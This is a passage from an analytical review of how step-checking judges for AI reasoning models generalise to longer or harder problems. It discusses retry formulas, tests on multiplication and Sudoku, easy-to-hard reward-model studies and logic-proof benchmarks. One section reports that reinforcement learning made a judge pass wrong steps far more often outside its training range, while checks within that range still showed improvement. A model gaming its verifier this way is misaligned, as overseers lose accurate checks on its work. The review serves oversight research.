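The accuracy on an *n*-step problem is this quantity to the power *n*, compared with μⁿ without a judge. Retrying therefore helps exactly when *a* + *r* is less than 1. A judge that accepts steps regardless of their quality has *a* + *r* equal to 1, so any judge better than chance will help.

If the solver is right 90% of the time and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of right steps, accuracy is:

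| Depth | No judge | Retrying, *a* = 20% | Retrying, *a* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 91% | 79% |
| 20 | 12% | 61% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 9% | 0.3% |

Accuracy still decays exponentially with a judge, but more slowly. It halves every 7 steps without a judge, every 12 with the worse judge and every 28 with the better one.

Yu and colleagues also derive the expected number of attempts that go into a correct answer, *n* divided by μ(1 − *r*) + (1 − μ)*a*. For 20 steps and *a* at 20%, this is about 24. The solver could instead write whole solutions and discard any with a rejected step. If the judge treats steps after an error like any others, the accepted solutions are right just as often, 61% of the time, but the solver has to write about 830 steps on average for each one accepted.

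Retrying changes which error matters more, because false rejections then mostly add time, while false acceptances accumulate in the answer. With the false acceptance rate *a* at 20%, raising the false rejection rate *r* from 10% to 50% still lowers accuracy at 20 steps from 61% to 42%, and it raises the expected number of attempts from 24 to 43. Yu and colleagues conclude that a high false rejection rate is the worse fault when attempts are limited.

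All this assumes that the tenth attempt at a step is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a step that the solver has just failed is probably one it finds hard. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), a language model that resumed just before a token it had previously got wrong completed the text correctly 33% of the time. Going back one token further raised this to 37%, and going back eight tokens raised it to 79%. Repeated attempts from a bad position may therefore mostly repeat the failure.

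Yu and colleagues cover this case with a stricter condition, which guarantees an improvement even if μ falls and *r* rises with each attempt:

$$\frac{r_1}{k(1-\mu_1)} + a_{\max} < 1$$

Here *r*₁ and μ₁ are the values on the first attempt, and *a*_max is the highest false acceptance rate on any attempt. The chance that the solver proposes a right step and the judge accepts it shrinks from one attempt to the next, and *k* is the smallest factor by which it is multiplied. For a solver that is right 90% of the time and a judge with *a* at 20%, the condition requires *r* to be below 8% even if nothing deteriorates (*k* = 1), and below 4% if *k* is one half. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the judge in the table has an *r* of 10% and doesn't meet it, but retrying still clearly helps.

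In the second arrangement they analyse, the solver also withdraws the previous step after a fixed number of rejections at one position. On deep enough problems this beats simple retrying if the number of attempts isn't too small and the judge rejects steps more often from a wrong position than from a right one. Under some conditions accuracy stops falling with depth. If, in the running example with *a* at 20%, the judge rejects 80% of steps proposed from a wrong position and the solver gets four attempts at each position, their formulas give an accuracy of about 92% at 20 steps and at any greater depth. The judge must be able to tell when the solver is in a wrong position, which isn't possible in last-digit arithmetic from the current digit alone, because a wrong digit looks just like a right one.

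### Tests on multiplication and Sudoku

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on very small transformers, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, trained from scratch. Each network both solved problems and judged steps, and it learned to judge from its own proposed steps, which a program had labelled. The training problems were multiplications in which the larger number had up to 8 digits, and Sudoku puzzles with 9 to 53 blanks. The tests also included multiplications in which the larger number had 9 or 10 digits, and puzzles with 54 to 62 blanks.

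These larger problems are only slightly deeper, so the experiment mainly tests size and only weakly tests depth. In one step of a multiplication, the network picks a digit value, such as 7, clears every 7 from one of the two numbers and adds the corresponding products to a running total. Nine steps are enough for a number of any length. A random 8-digit number contains about 5.2 different non-zero digits and a random 10-digit number about 5.9, so the extra digits add less than one step on average. They mostly add work within each step. The Sudoku networks can also fill several cells in one step.

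The judge's error rates nevertheless changed a great deal. The rates below are for the largest network before any reinforcement learning. "Trained sizes" means the harder part of the training range, 6 to 8 digits or 36 to 53 blanks.

| Task and type of label | False acceptance, trained sizes | False acceptance, larger sizes | False rejection, trained sizes | False rejection, larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
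| Multiplication, one label per step | 1.4% | 1.3% | 13.9% | 86.4% |
| Multiplication, one label per elementary calculation | 2.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 18.3% |
| Sudoku, one label per step | 50.5% | 75.2% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Sudoku, one label per cell | 15.4% | 28.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On larger multiplications the judge rejected nearly everything, while on Sudoku grids with more empty cells it accepted more errors. In both tasks, the judge with finer labels had much lower combined error at the larger sizes. This is plausibly because checking one elementary product or one cell is much the same task at any size, while judging a whole step requires checking more as the step gets wider.

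On problems of the sizes used in training, retrying usually helped. With the finer labels, it raised the largest network's accuracy from 65.9% to 76.4% on multiplication and from 46.9% to 57.9% on Sudoku. Letting the network also withdraw earlier steps raised Sudoku accuracy further, to 70.7%, but lowered multiplication accuracy to 73.5%. This fits the theory, since an error in a Sudoku grid eventually produces a visible clash, whereas a wrong running total looks like any other number. On larger problems, retrying barely changed multiplication accuracy (from 9.2% to 9.4%) but raised Sudoku accuracy from 0.7% to 8.2%, and to 14.4% with withdrawals.

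The simple formula did not always hold. On multiplications of 6 to 8 digits, the smallest network with one label per step had an *a* of 3.8% and an *r* of 37.6%. Although *a* + *r* is far below 1, retrying lowered its accuracy from 52.7% to 44.6%. The stricter condition does not guarantee an improvement here because *r* is too high. The discrepancy is bigger in the top row of the table at the larger sizes, where about 75% of the network's proposed steps were right. For six steps, the formulas predict an accuracy of 18% without retrying and 83% with it, but the actual figures were 1.1% and 1.3%. One reason is probably that errors concentrate on hard steps, which an average hides. Another is the limit of 64 attempts, after which the network continues without a judge. With an *r* of 86%, six steps would use about 57 attempts on average.

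Yu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy improved at the trained sizes and hardly moved at the larger ones. The judge became more lenient: in 20 of the 25 cases where the false rejection rate fell by more than 5 percentage points, the false acceptance rate rose. (One sentence in their discussion of this trade attaches the symbols for the two rates the wrong way round, but their definitions and tables make the direction clear.)

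The trade-off was worst outside the training range. For the largest network with one label per step, false rejections on 9- and 10-digit multiplications fell from 86.4% to 39.3%, but false acceptances rose from 1.3% to 80.3%. This left the judge with a balanced accuracy of 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On 6 to 8 digits, the same training raised balanced accuracy slightly, from 92% to 95%, so a developer who could check the judge only at the trained sizes would have seen an improvement.

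The reward explains the direction of the change. Each false rejection uses up part of a limited budget, and learning to pass more steps is an easier way to avoid false rejections than learning to judge better. Yu and colleagues also replaced the 4-million-parameter network's verdicts on multiplication steps with correct ones plus controlled noise, and let the network choose when to request a verdict. With false acceptances held at 10%, the network ended up requesting verdicts on about 60% of steps when false rejections were also at 10%, but stopped requesting them when false rejections were at 40%.

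### What theory guarantees for a learned judge

The formulas take *a* and *r* as given, but a learned judge's error rates depend on its training. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on the mistakes such a judge makes while it learns. The judge looks for the first wrong step in each solution it receives, and an expert then gives the correct answer. The solutions can come in any order. If the judge names a step too late, it has passed a wrong step, and if it names one too early, it has rejected a right one.

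Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules for judging steps and one of them is perfect. A judge that follows the majority of the rules not yet ruled out will make at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining rules. A judge that must never pass a wrong step has to reject whatever any remaining rule rejects. For some sets of rules, this can lead to 1,023 false rejections. Permitting a single false acceptance can reduce that to one mistake in total. Balcan and colleagues define a measure of a set of rules that gives the exact minimum number of mistakes for any permitted number of false acceptances.

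None of these bounds grows with solution length, as long as one candidate rule is perfect at that length. They hold even if forty-step solutions follow a run of four-step ones. But the expert has to correct the judge on the forty-step solutions too, so the bounds don't apply when nobody can label those solutions.

Balcan and colleagues' second main result combines the judge with a weak solver. The solver needs only some minimum chance, say 50%, of proposing a correct next step whenever the work so far is correct. On its own, such a solver might complete a 32-step problem once in four billion attempts. With the judge, it retries each rejected step up to a fixed limit and answers "I don't know" if every attempt at a step fails. For a 50% solver and a 1% chance of failing through bad luck, the limit is 12 attempts per step for 4-step problems and 17 for 32-step problems. They prove that training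 can hold the share of problems that receive a wrong solution below any chosen level. This share counts whole solutions, so it doesn't compound with depth like the errors in the earlier formulas.

Like the 2025 theorem by some of the same researchers, however, the guarantee assumes that training and use share the same maximum length and the same distribution of problems. The expert must also be able to label steps anywhere in a full-length solution, and the number of labels needed grows slightly faster than the length. The theorem therefore shows that errors need not accumulate if supervision reaches the full depth, but it does not cover supervision that stops at four steps.

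They also prove that the judge may need to learn from its own mistakes as it works with the solver. A solver's behaviour can depend on earlier verdicts, so that when the judge rejects a correct step, the solver starts to propose a bad step that it would almost never have proposed otherwise. A judge trained only on records of the solver working with a perfect judge has no examples of this in its training data, since a perfect judge never rejects a correct step. For some sets of rules, such a judge must either reject correct steps at a substantial rate or pass wrong ones far more often than a judge trained on its own interactions. Depth makes this worse because the judge is more likely to reject a correct step somewhere in a longer solution.

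### Steps that are right but lead nowhere

A solution can consist entirely of correct steps and still never reach an answer. This can happen in a proof, where the solver chooses what to do next, but not in last-digit arithmetic, where the problem determines every operation. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their judge checks only whether steps are legitimate. To guarantee a finished solution, they have to assume that the expert also rejects steps that make no progress.

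Fadeeva and colleagues give an example from competition mathematics. A sequence starts at a positive integer *a*, and each later term is double the previous one plus 1. The task is to find how many terms *x*, counting from the first, can all make 2ˣ − 1 prime. The answer is two. A search guided by step scores produced a solution that listed the terms, 2*a* + 1, 4*a* + 3 and so on, up to the twenty-first, and never began the argument about primes. The judge scored the first of these steps 0.999 and the others 1.000. The four steps of a successful solution scored between 0.90 and 0.99, and the product of those scores is 0.79. The useless solution therefore scores higher than the proof whether step scores are combined by taking their product or their minimum.

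The same pattern appeared in their averages over five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The solver was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the judge a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. A search that always kept the partial solutions with the best step scores reached 46.0% accuracy, slightly worse than a single unguided sample (47.9%). Guiding the same search with a second model, which predicted whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer, raised accuracy to 58.7%.

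Useless steps did much less harm when the scores influenced which steps the solver kept but the solver didn't always choose the highest-scoring one. Fadeeva and colleagues' method works this way, then takes a vote among five solutions. At its best setting, it reached 61.8% with step scores alone, 62.4% with predicted outcomes alone and 63.1% with both.

Predicting outcomes is harder to extend to deep problems than checking steps is. Fadeeva and colleagues trained their predictor on labels drawn from a solver's continuations, with ten continuations for each partial solution. If a solver gets 90% of steps right and has 28 steps to go, about 5% of its continuations will succeed, and more than half the time all ten will fail. A promising partial solution would then often get a score of zero in the training data, the same as a hopeless one.

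## Reward models trained on easier mathematics and used on harder mathematics

In 2024, Sun and colleagues trained judges on easier competition problems and used them on harder ones, an experiment that later work on easy-trained judges usually cites. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 counted as easy, and the models could learn from their solutions and answers. Levels 4 and 5 counted as hard, and the models got only the questions. The solvers and judges were versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. Both sizes are very weak by current standards, so their scores are useful mainly for comparison with each other. The test set was MATH500, a standard sample of 500 problems from all five levels.

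### Two sources of step labels and three judges

Sun and colleagues used two sets of labels, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. OpenAI's PRM800K pairs GPT-4 solutions with human verdicts on each step. Math-Shepherd estimates its labels from a solver's continuations, so it requires only the final answer to each problem and no human verdicts. The solvers in the Math-Shepherd experiments were trained on MetaMath, a collection of solutions by ChatGPT.

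Sun and colleagues trained an outcome reward model, a process reward model and a combined model that learned from both kinds of label. The combined model scores each step for correctness and then the whole solution. With PRM800K, the outcome and process models were about equally useful for choosing among solutions, with the process model slightly ahead on hard problems, and the combined model beat both. With Math-Shepherd, adding outcome labels made little difference. They suggest this is because Math-Shepherd's step labels already derive from final answers.

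The outcome judge did better than its training might suggest. Sun and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed more with the process judge's than with the final-answer labels it had trained on, so it had apparently learned something about whether the steps were sound. If it had learned only which final answers look plausible, there would be little reason to expect it to work on harder problems.

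### Choosing among many solutions

The first use of the judges was re-ranking, which Sun and colleagues did in two ways. Best-of-*n* keeps the solution with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} s_i$$

Here *aᵢ* is the answer that solution *i* reaches and *sᵢ* is the judge's score for that solution. If every score were equal, this would be an ordinary majority vote, so any improvement over majority voting on hard problems must come from the judge's scores.

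In one level-5 problem, a robot covers a kilometre in 2.5 hours and a hallway in 90 seconds, and the task is to find the hallway's length. The most common answer, 36 metres, comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 without converting the units. It got 139 votes, against 99 for the correct answer of 10 metres. The combined judge's scores added up to 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the right one, so weighted voting chose correctly. (Sun and colleagues picked this example to show how the judge helps.)

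Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting in these experiments, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones. It also beat best-of-*n*, possibly because picking the single top score gives more weight to solutions that the judge overrates. The larger judge helped the smaller solver a lot, and even the smaller judge helped the larger solver. The combined judge was most useful on algebra and precalculus and least useful on counting and probability. Sun and colleagues report a best result of 52.5% on all 500 problems, for a 34-billion-parameter solver with 1,024 solutions per problem. Easy-trained solvers of that size scored 43% to 46% with majority voting among 256 solutions, though the larger number of samples could explain part of the difference.

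These results are good evidence that the scores were informative on hard problems, but weaker evidence that any single verdict was reliable. In the robot problem, the right answer wins if its solutions score on average at least about 1.4 times (139/99) as much as the wrong ones. A judge could often misjudge individual solutions and still meet that condition.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the larger gain on hard problems that judges generalize from easy to hard better than solvers do. That doesn't follow, because hard problems also leave more room for improvement. Suppose majority voting solves 80% of easy problems and a perfect judge could raise this to 90%, while on hard problems the figures are 25% and 60%. A judge that achieves half of the possible improvement on easy problems and only a third on hard ones would gain 5 points on the easy problems and about 12 on the hard ones, even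 though it judges the hard ones less well.

The solvers had also generalized rather well already. On the full test set, the smaller solver scored 19.8% after training on easy PRM800K solutions and 20.6% after training on all levels. On hard problems alone, the easy-trained solver scored higher, at 12.2% to 9.9%. Showing that judges generalize better would require the same comparison between easy-trained judges and judges trained on all levels, but the re-ranking experiments used only easy-trained judges.

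The NeurIPS version of the study adds a test on programming problems from the APPS collection. Sun and colleagues trained solvers and outcome judges on introductory problems, then also tested them on 300 interview problems and 100 competition problems. With one sampled program per problem, the larger solver passed all the tests for 10 interview problems and for none of the competition problems. When the judge chose among 16 programs per problem, those numbers rose to 32 and 3. The judge was clearly better than a random choice on interview problems, although some of its success may have come from rejecting programs with obvious faults. The competition result is based on too few problems to show much.

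### Training the solver against the judge

Sun and colleagues also used the judges to supply rewards for training the smaller solver with reinforcement learning. They tried three methods. ReST-EM repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the good ones and fine-tunes on them. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of a better and a worse solution. PPO (proximal policy optimization) scores solutions as the solver writes them and adjusts the solver after each batch. All three could use the known final answers on easy questions, but on hard questions the only reward came from a process judge trained on easy problems.

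Sun and colleagues give percentages for easy problems, hard problems and all 500. Together these imply that the test set has 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, and with that split the percentages for every reinforcement learning run convert to whole numbers of problems:

| Further training | Judge scores | PRM800K, easy solved | PRM800K, hard solved | MetaMath, easy solved | MetaMath, hard solved |
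|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 67 | 32 (12.2%) | 105 | 39 (14.9%) |
| ReST-EM on easy questions | Nothing | 79 | 33 (12.6%) | 120 | 38 (14.5%) |
| PPO on easy questions | Nothing | 100 | 37 (14.1%) | 121 | 40 (15.3%) |
| DPO on easy questions | Easy questions | 100 | 32 (12.2%) | 128 | 42 (16.0%) |
| PPO on all questions | All questions | 108 | 39 (14.9%) | 128 | 42 (16.0%) |
| DPO on all questions | All questions | Not reported | Not reported | 118 | 28 (10.7%) |

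With PPO, adding the judge and the hard questions raised the number of hard problems solved from 37 to 39 with one dataset and from 40 to 42 with the other. Two problems are too few to establish an effect. Even if the second solver solved everything the first did plus two more, chance alone would favor it on both of those problems one time in four. The two solvers probably differed on other problems too, which would make the evidence weaker. The standard error of a score near 15% on 262 problems is about six problems. Easy problems account for most of the improvement, with 8 of the 10 extra problems solved with PRM800K and 7 of the 9 with MetaMath.

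The second PPO run also adds both a judge and more questions. No PPO run used the judge on easy questions only, so the table can't separate the two effects. The DPO runs come closer to separating them. On easy questions, Sun and colleagues gave each solution a judge's score between 0 and 1, plus 1 if its final answer was right, and kept a pair only if the totals differed by more than 1. A pair therefore needed one right solution and one wrong one, and the judge had to prefer the right one, so the judge only filtered pairs that the final answers had already labelled. The solver trained on these pairs reached 34.0% on the full test set, the same as the best PPO solver, without the judge ever scoring a hard problem during training. When DPO included hard questions, the solver got 28 hard problems right, which was 14 fewer than with easy questions only and 11 fewer than before any reinforcement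 learning.

The abstract highlights the 34.0% result, which beat the 33.0% of an earlier solver trained on all levels. The difference is five problems out of 500, and the DPO run shows that reaching 34.0% did not require judging hard problems. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so correct answers to hard problems had a small influence on the result. Reinforcement learning on easy problems clearly improved the solvers on easy problems, but these runs provide almost no evidence that rewards from a judge trained on easy problems help on hard ones.

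### What the scores do not measure

Sun and colleagues deliberately chose the solver's performance after re-ranking, rather than the judge's accuracy, as their main measure. The NeurIPS version adds a table of judge accuracies for the smaller PRM800K judges. On individual steps, the outcome judge was right 64.3% of the time, the process judge 80.4% (in a row mislabelled as a second outcome judge) and the combined judge 79.8%. On whole solutions to MATH500 problems, the outcome judge was right 71.7% of the time, the process judge 63.5% and the combined judge 74.4%. Each test had equal numbers of right and wrong items. The results are pooled across difficulty levels, so an overall accuracy of 74% could mean 74% on every level, or 84% on easy problems and 64% on hard ones.

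Pooling easy and hard problems also gives the judge a shortcut, which is to guess from difficulty alone. Before reinforcement learning, the PRM800K solver got 67 easy problems and 32 hard ones right. If its sampled solutions followed the same pattern, 68% of the right ones were for easy problems, compared with 43% of the wrong ones. A judge that accepted every solution to an easy-looking problem and rejected the rest, without reading any of them, would score about 62.5%, nearly as high as the process judge. The process judge did not necessarily work this way, since it also helped with re-ranking, which compares solutions to the same problem and so makes the shortcut useless. Still, accuracy on whole solutions can show how far a judge's skill extends only if each difficulty level has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

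A bigger limitation for the question of depth is that MATH levels are human grades of difficulty, and a difficult problem can have a short solution. The robot problem is at level 5, the highest, but takes only a few operations: divide 1,000 metres by 2.5 hours, multiply by 90 and divide by 3,600. It is hard because it mixes units. Sun and colleagues also use a level 4 problem that asks how many sides a regular polygon has if each interior angle is 6.5 times the exterior angle, which takes only a few lines of algebra. Many problems at levels 1 to 3 are probably deeper than these two. The study therefore tests graded difficulty, and a judge could do well on it without judging a derivation longer than those it had trained on.

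### Solvers that learn from easy questions

The study by Hase and colleagues, which recovered 70% to 100% of the supervision gap, comes closer to varying depth in two of its four datasets. In GSM8K, easy word problems take two or three steps and hard ones take six to eleven. In StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions, easy questions combine one or two facts and hard ones combine four or five. For these datasets, the main model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, was given eight worked examples in its prompt, and easy examples worked nearly as well as hard ones. When Hase and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on 160 problems, recovery stayed between 70% and 100% on StrategyQA and the two science datasets. The one clear exception was GSM8K, where hard problems have more steps and recovery fell below 70%.

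The results also weakened when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science and mathematics questions, training on 8th-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on 3rd-grade science examples recovered 57%. The drop is arguably small for questions meant for eight-year-olds, but it suggests that recovery depends on how far the training questions are from the test questions. A forty-step derivation may be further from a four-step one than the test questions were from the training questions in any of these comparisons.

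Hase and colleagues' practical argument for easy data is that hard questions cost more to label and labellers make more mistakes on them. In one simulation, they gave college questions twice the rate of wrong labels that they gave easy college-preparatory questions. Once the rates reached 20% and 10%, training on the easy questions gave better results on college questions than training on college questions did. Shallow labels can therefore be the better choice when supervisors make many mistakes on deep problems, even if some skill is lost.

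This evidence is mostly about models answering questions themselves. On GSM8K and StrategyQA, the models wrote their own reasoning and answers, and none assessed anyone else's work. One of the methods for the science questions resembles a judge. It learns a single set of weights for scoring each answer option from the model's internal representation of the question and that option, and it picks the option with the highest score. But the options have no derivations, and the incorrect ones came from the people who wrote the test. A judge of long solutions has to find mistakes inside a solver's argument, and these can be much harder to spot than a wrong option in a science quiz.

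Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, rather than teach it a new skill. They also can't rule out that some of the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. If their explanation is right, it probably applies to judges too. Llemma had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics before Sun and colleagues trained it on levels 1 to 3, so only its labels were limited to those levels. Easy labels might then be enough for any problem the model could already assess, but of little use for other problems.

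### Retests with newer solvers

In 2025, Kordi and colleagues retested easy-to-hard generalization, using language models' results to estimate difficulty. They sorted each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, each time training on one group and testing on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, until some models did worse than without fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest group did well on the next few groups, but their performance fell quickly in the harder half. The Qwen models had better results on GSM8K, but the Llama models showed no benefit on most of its groups.

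Kordi and colleagues present this as a challenge to both earlier studies. The challenge to Hase and colleagues is fair, but the two studies use different measures. Kordi and colleagues measure the gain over an untrained model and leave out the case where a model is trained and tested on the same group, so a small gain from easy data can still be most of the gain that hard data would have given. The challenge to Sun and colleagues is weaker, because they had already argued that solvers often fail to generalize and that judges might do better, and Kordi and colleagues tested no judges.

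Reinforcement learning has given solvers mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark that controls the complexity of its mathematical problems, reports that solvers trained on complexity levels 1 and 2 improved consistently at level 3, but that gains leveled off as complexity rose. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), solvers trained on easier levels failed to generalize to harder ones, while those trained on the hardest levels did best across the full range. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen solvers on 802 tasks below a complexity cutoff. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved results above the cutoff, and reinforcement learning worked best.

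The contrast between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the last of these studies may explain part of the disagreement, since Kordi and colleagues used only fine-tuning. But it can't explain all of it, because the solvers in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* were also trained with reinforcement learning.

### Judges trained on grade-school problems and short word lists

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about judges. The researchers trained judges only on GSM8K and tested them on MATH500, a wider gap than the one between levels 3 and 4. Their generative verifier checks each solution 32 times and scores it by the average probability of the verdict "yes". Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training checks using a correct solution as a reference, and the researchers kept only the checks that reached the right verdict.

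Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 28% of the MATH500 problems with a single attempt at each. Using the generative verifier to choose among 32 attempts raised this to 44.6%, which beat majority voting. An outcome reward model trained on the same problems also helped, but the generative verifier matched its 32-attempt result with only about five attempts. In one MATH solution, the solver simplified −1 + 3(*x* − 8)/2 to 3*x*/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The outcome reward model scored the solution 0.827, whereas the generative verifier recomputed the line, found the mistake and scored it 0.438.

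The same judges helped on multiple-choice mathematics. On high-school questions, accuracy rose from 52.2% for single attempts to 74.8% with the outcome reward model and 76.1% with the generative verifier. On college questions, it rose less, from 47.6% to 53.0% and 56.1% respectively. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the judges classified MATH solutions correctly, which Sun and colleagues did not do separately for hard problems. Larger judges were more accurate, and generative verifiers were more accurate than outcome reward models at every size. However, no judge in the comparison had trained on MATH, so it's unclear how much accuracy was lost by training on grade-school problems instead. These tests also mix greater difficulty with new subject matter, and neither difficulty nor subject matter is a measure of depth.

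Zhang and colleagues' experiments with word lists come closer to limiting depth. One task is to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "Noah Paul Elisha Rebecca" becomes "hlaa", and the other is to sort a list alphabetically. They trained judges with 2 billion parameters on lists of two to four words, then tested them on lists of six words for the letter task and five for sorting. Averaged over the two tasks, the generative verifier raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%, almost as high as a perfect judge choosing among the same solutions. The outcome reward model did clearly worse.

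A program wrote the training checks for these tasks, and they were always correct. In the letter task, each check compared the number of letters with the number of words, then confirmed the letters one by one. In the sorting task, it confirmed that the words matched the original list, then compared neighbouring words. The judge therefore had a correct label for every small operation. Yu and colleagues likewise found, in tests on multiplication and Sudoku, that judges with finer labels made fewer errors on larger problems.

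Zhang and colleagues correctly call this length generalization, because a longer list requires more checks, each as shallow as before. A judge can check the sixth letter without the result for the fifth, and can compare any two neighbouring words without having compared the others. In a last-digit chain, however, the final digit depends on every operation before it, so the problem can't be split up this way.

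## True-or-false judges trained on short proofs and tested on longer ones

In a logical proof, later steps usually depend on earlier ones. Tong and colleagues built PITA, a set of more than 23 million logical statements, to test whether judges trained on short proofs still give the right verdict when the proof is long. The statements combine variables such as *p* and *q* with "and", "or" and "implies". A statement counts as true if it holds for every combination of true and false values of its variables, and as false otherwise. The judge reads a statement and answers true or false.

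The judge must decide whether the statement is true without being given a proof, so it has to do part of the solving itself. A low score could therefore mean that it is bad at finding long proofs, even if it could reliably check a finished one.

For every statement, a program searched for a proof and recorded each step in Lean, a formal language for proofs that a computer can check. The program tried one option at a time and backtracked from dead ends. The record ends with a success mark if the program found a proof, and with a failure mark if every option failed.

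Tong and colleagues trained two kinds of judge from the same pretrained models. An immediate judge learned only from statements and their verdicts, and it answers at once. A proof-writing judge learned from the full search records, and it writes its own record before giving a verdict. This resembles a generative verifier, except that the judge searches for a proof instead of checking someone else's work. They trained both judges on statements whose records were no longer than the median for their family, then tested them on statements with longer records. Both were accurate on new statements of the trained lengths, so their errors on longer ones mostly come from the change in length.

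### Four families of statements

| Family | Contents | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | "And", "or" and "implies", with up to five atoms | *p* implies (*p* or *q*) | True |
| IMPLY | Only "implies", with up to seven atoms | *p* implies ((*q* implies *r*) implies *q*) | False when *p* is true and *q* is false |
| OR | One variable implies a list joined by "or" | *p* implies (*q*₁ or *p* or *q*₂ or *q*₃ or *q*₄) | True, because *p* is in the list |
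| PHP | Variants of the pigeonhole principle | If pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or 3 and pigeon 2 is in hole 3, then both are in hole 2 or both are in hole 3 | False, because pigeon 1 may be in hole 1 |

An atom is one appearance of a variable or of the constants "true" and "false". Under the pigeonhole principle, if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. PITA's variants limit which holes each pigeon can use and which pairs count as sharing. The length of proofs of such statements can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes.

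Tong and colleagues measure depth as the number of distinct proof states in the search record, including those on dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements with a given number of atoms. Two statements count as the same if they differ only in variable names or in the order or grouping of a list joined by "and" or "or". FULL and IMPLY are broad and generally shallow, while OR and PHP are narrow, and PHP is the deepest of the four. The longer records can still be quite short. In one FULL example, the record reached 7 states when the deepest training record had 4.

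This measure counts the work done by one search method, which doesn't always match the number of dependent steps. In OR, the search removes one part of the list at a time, so a long list gives a deep record. But the comparisons between *p* and the listed variables don't depend on each other, so long OR statements test length, as Zhang and colleagues' word lists do.

PHP is a better test of depth but has a different weakness. Its 51,000 statements come from only 36 underlying conditions, with the brackets placed in every possible way. Moving the brackets never changes whether a statement is true, but it can change the length of the search. An immediate judge may therefore recognize a test condition that it saw in training with a short record.

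### Verdicts on longer proofs

The table shows average results on the longer statements for Qwen2.5-Coder models. The models have 32 billion parameters for the first three families and 7 billion for PHP, the largest size Tong and colleagues could train on PHP.

| Family and judge | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL, immediate | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0% | 79.7% |
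| FULL, proof-writing | 88.3% | 9.4% | 2.3% | 87.9–88.9% |
| IMPLY, immediate | 34.8% | 65.2% | 0% | 59.1% |
| IMPLY, proof-writing | 76.4% | 21.7% | 1.9% | 66.6–69.6% |
| OR, immediate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| OR, proof-writing | 96.6% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 96.2–97.1% |
| PHP, immediate | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0% | 90.5% |
| PHP, proof-writing | 36.6% | 14.0% | 49.4% | 33.8–59.4% |

(Balanced accuracy is a range where some attempts had no verdict, because the saved results don't record how many of those statements were true.)

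Writing a proof first helped on the two broad families and hurt on the two narrow ones. The gap on PHP averages 47 points here, and Tong and colleagues report a gap of up to 50 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. They found the same pattern with Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. On the broad families, writing a proof first helped most clearly in larger models.

Base rates explain much of the IMPLY result. In training, 99% of the IMPLY statements were true, but only 14% of the longer test statements were, probably in part because the search can stop once it has proved a true statement but must exhaust every option on a false one. The immediate judge accepted 73% of the false statements, much as if it had learned to answer "true" by default. A judge that always answered "false" would score 86% on the longer statements, better than either trained judge. With balanced accuracy, the advantage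 of writing a proof shrinks from 42 points to between 7 and 11. Results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points for the proof-writing judge on IMPLY.

On PHP, the proof-writing judge gave slightly fewer wrong verdicts than the immediate one, but on half of the statements it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without a verdict. In one case it matched the correct record for several thousand tokens, then numbered a state 100 instead of 59 and never finished, although the correct record would have fitted within the limit. More tokens might not close the gap, because only about 72% of the verdicts it did give were right, and the statements it finished may have been the easier ones.

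For oversight, a missing verdict is much less dangerous than a false acceptance. A developer can see that the judge didn't finish, then withhold the reward or use another check, but a false acceptance looks the same as a correct one.

A judge that writes proofs learns from far more text than one that answers at once, so its advantage on the broad families could come from better training rather than from writing proofs during the test. To separate the two explanations, Tong and colleagues made two copies of each proof-writing judge. One copy learned to answer at once, while the other kept training on proofs for about the same number of additional tokens. With 7-billion-parameter models, the copy that answered at once had a median accuracy of 69% on FULL and 30% on IMPLY, against 82% and 57% for the copy that wrote proofs. The copy that answered at once did better on OR, with 100% against 96.5%,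 and on PHP, with 48% against 2%, though the PHP models had only 0.5 billion parameters. Each figure comes from only four or five runs, but training on proofs doesn't seem to be enough to gain the benefit on the broad families.

### Right verdicts with faulty proofs

Tong and colleagues scored only the verdicts in their main comparison. In a separate test, they ran Lean on the records that one 7-billion-parameter judge per family wrote for 100 longer statements:

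| Family | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with a faulty record | "True" verdicts | "True" verdicts with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 86 | 14 | 29 | 19 |
| IMPLY | 59 | 36 | 37 | 1 |
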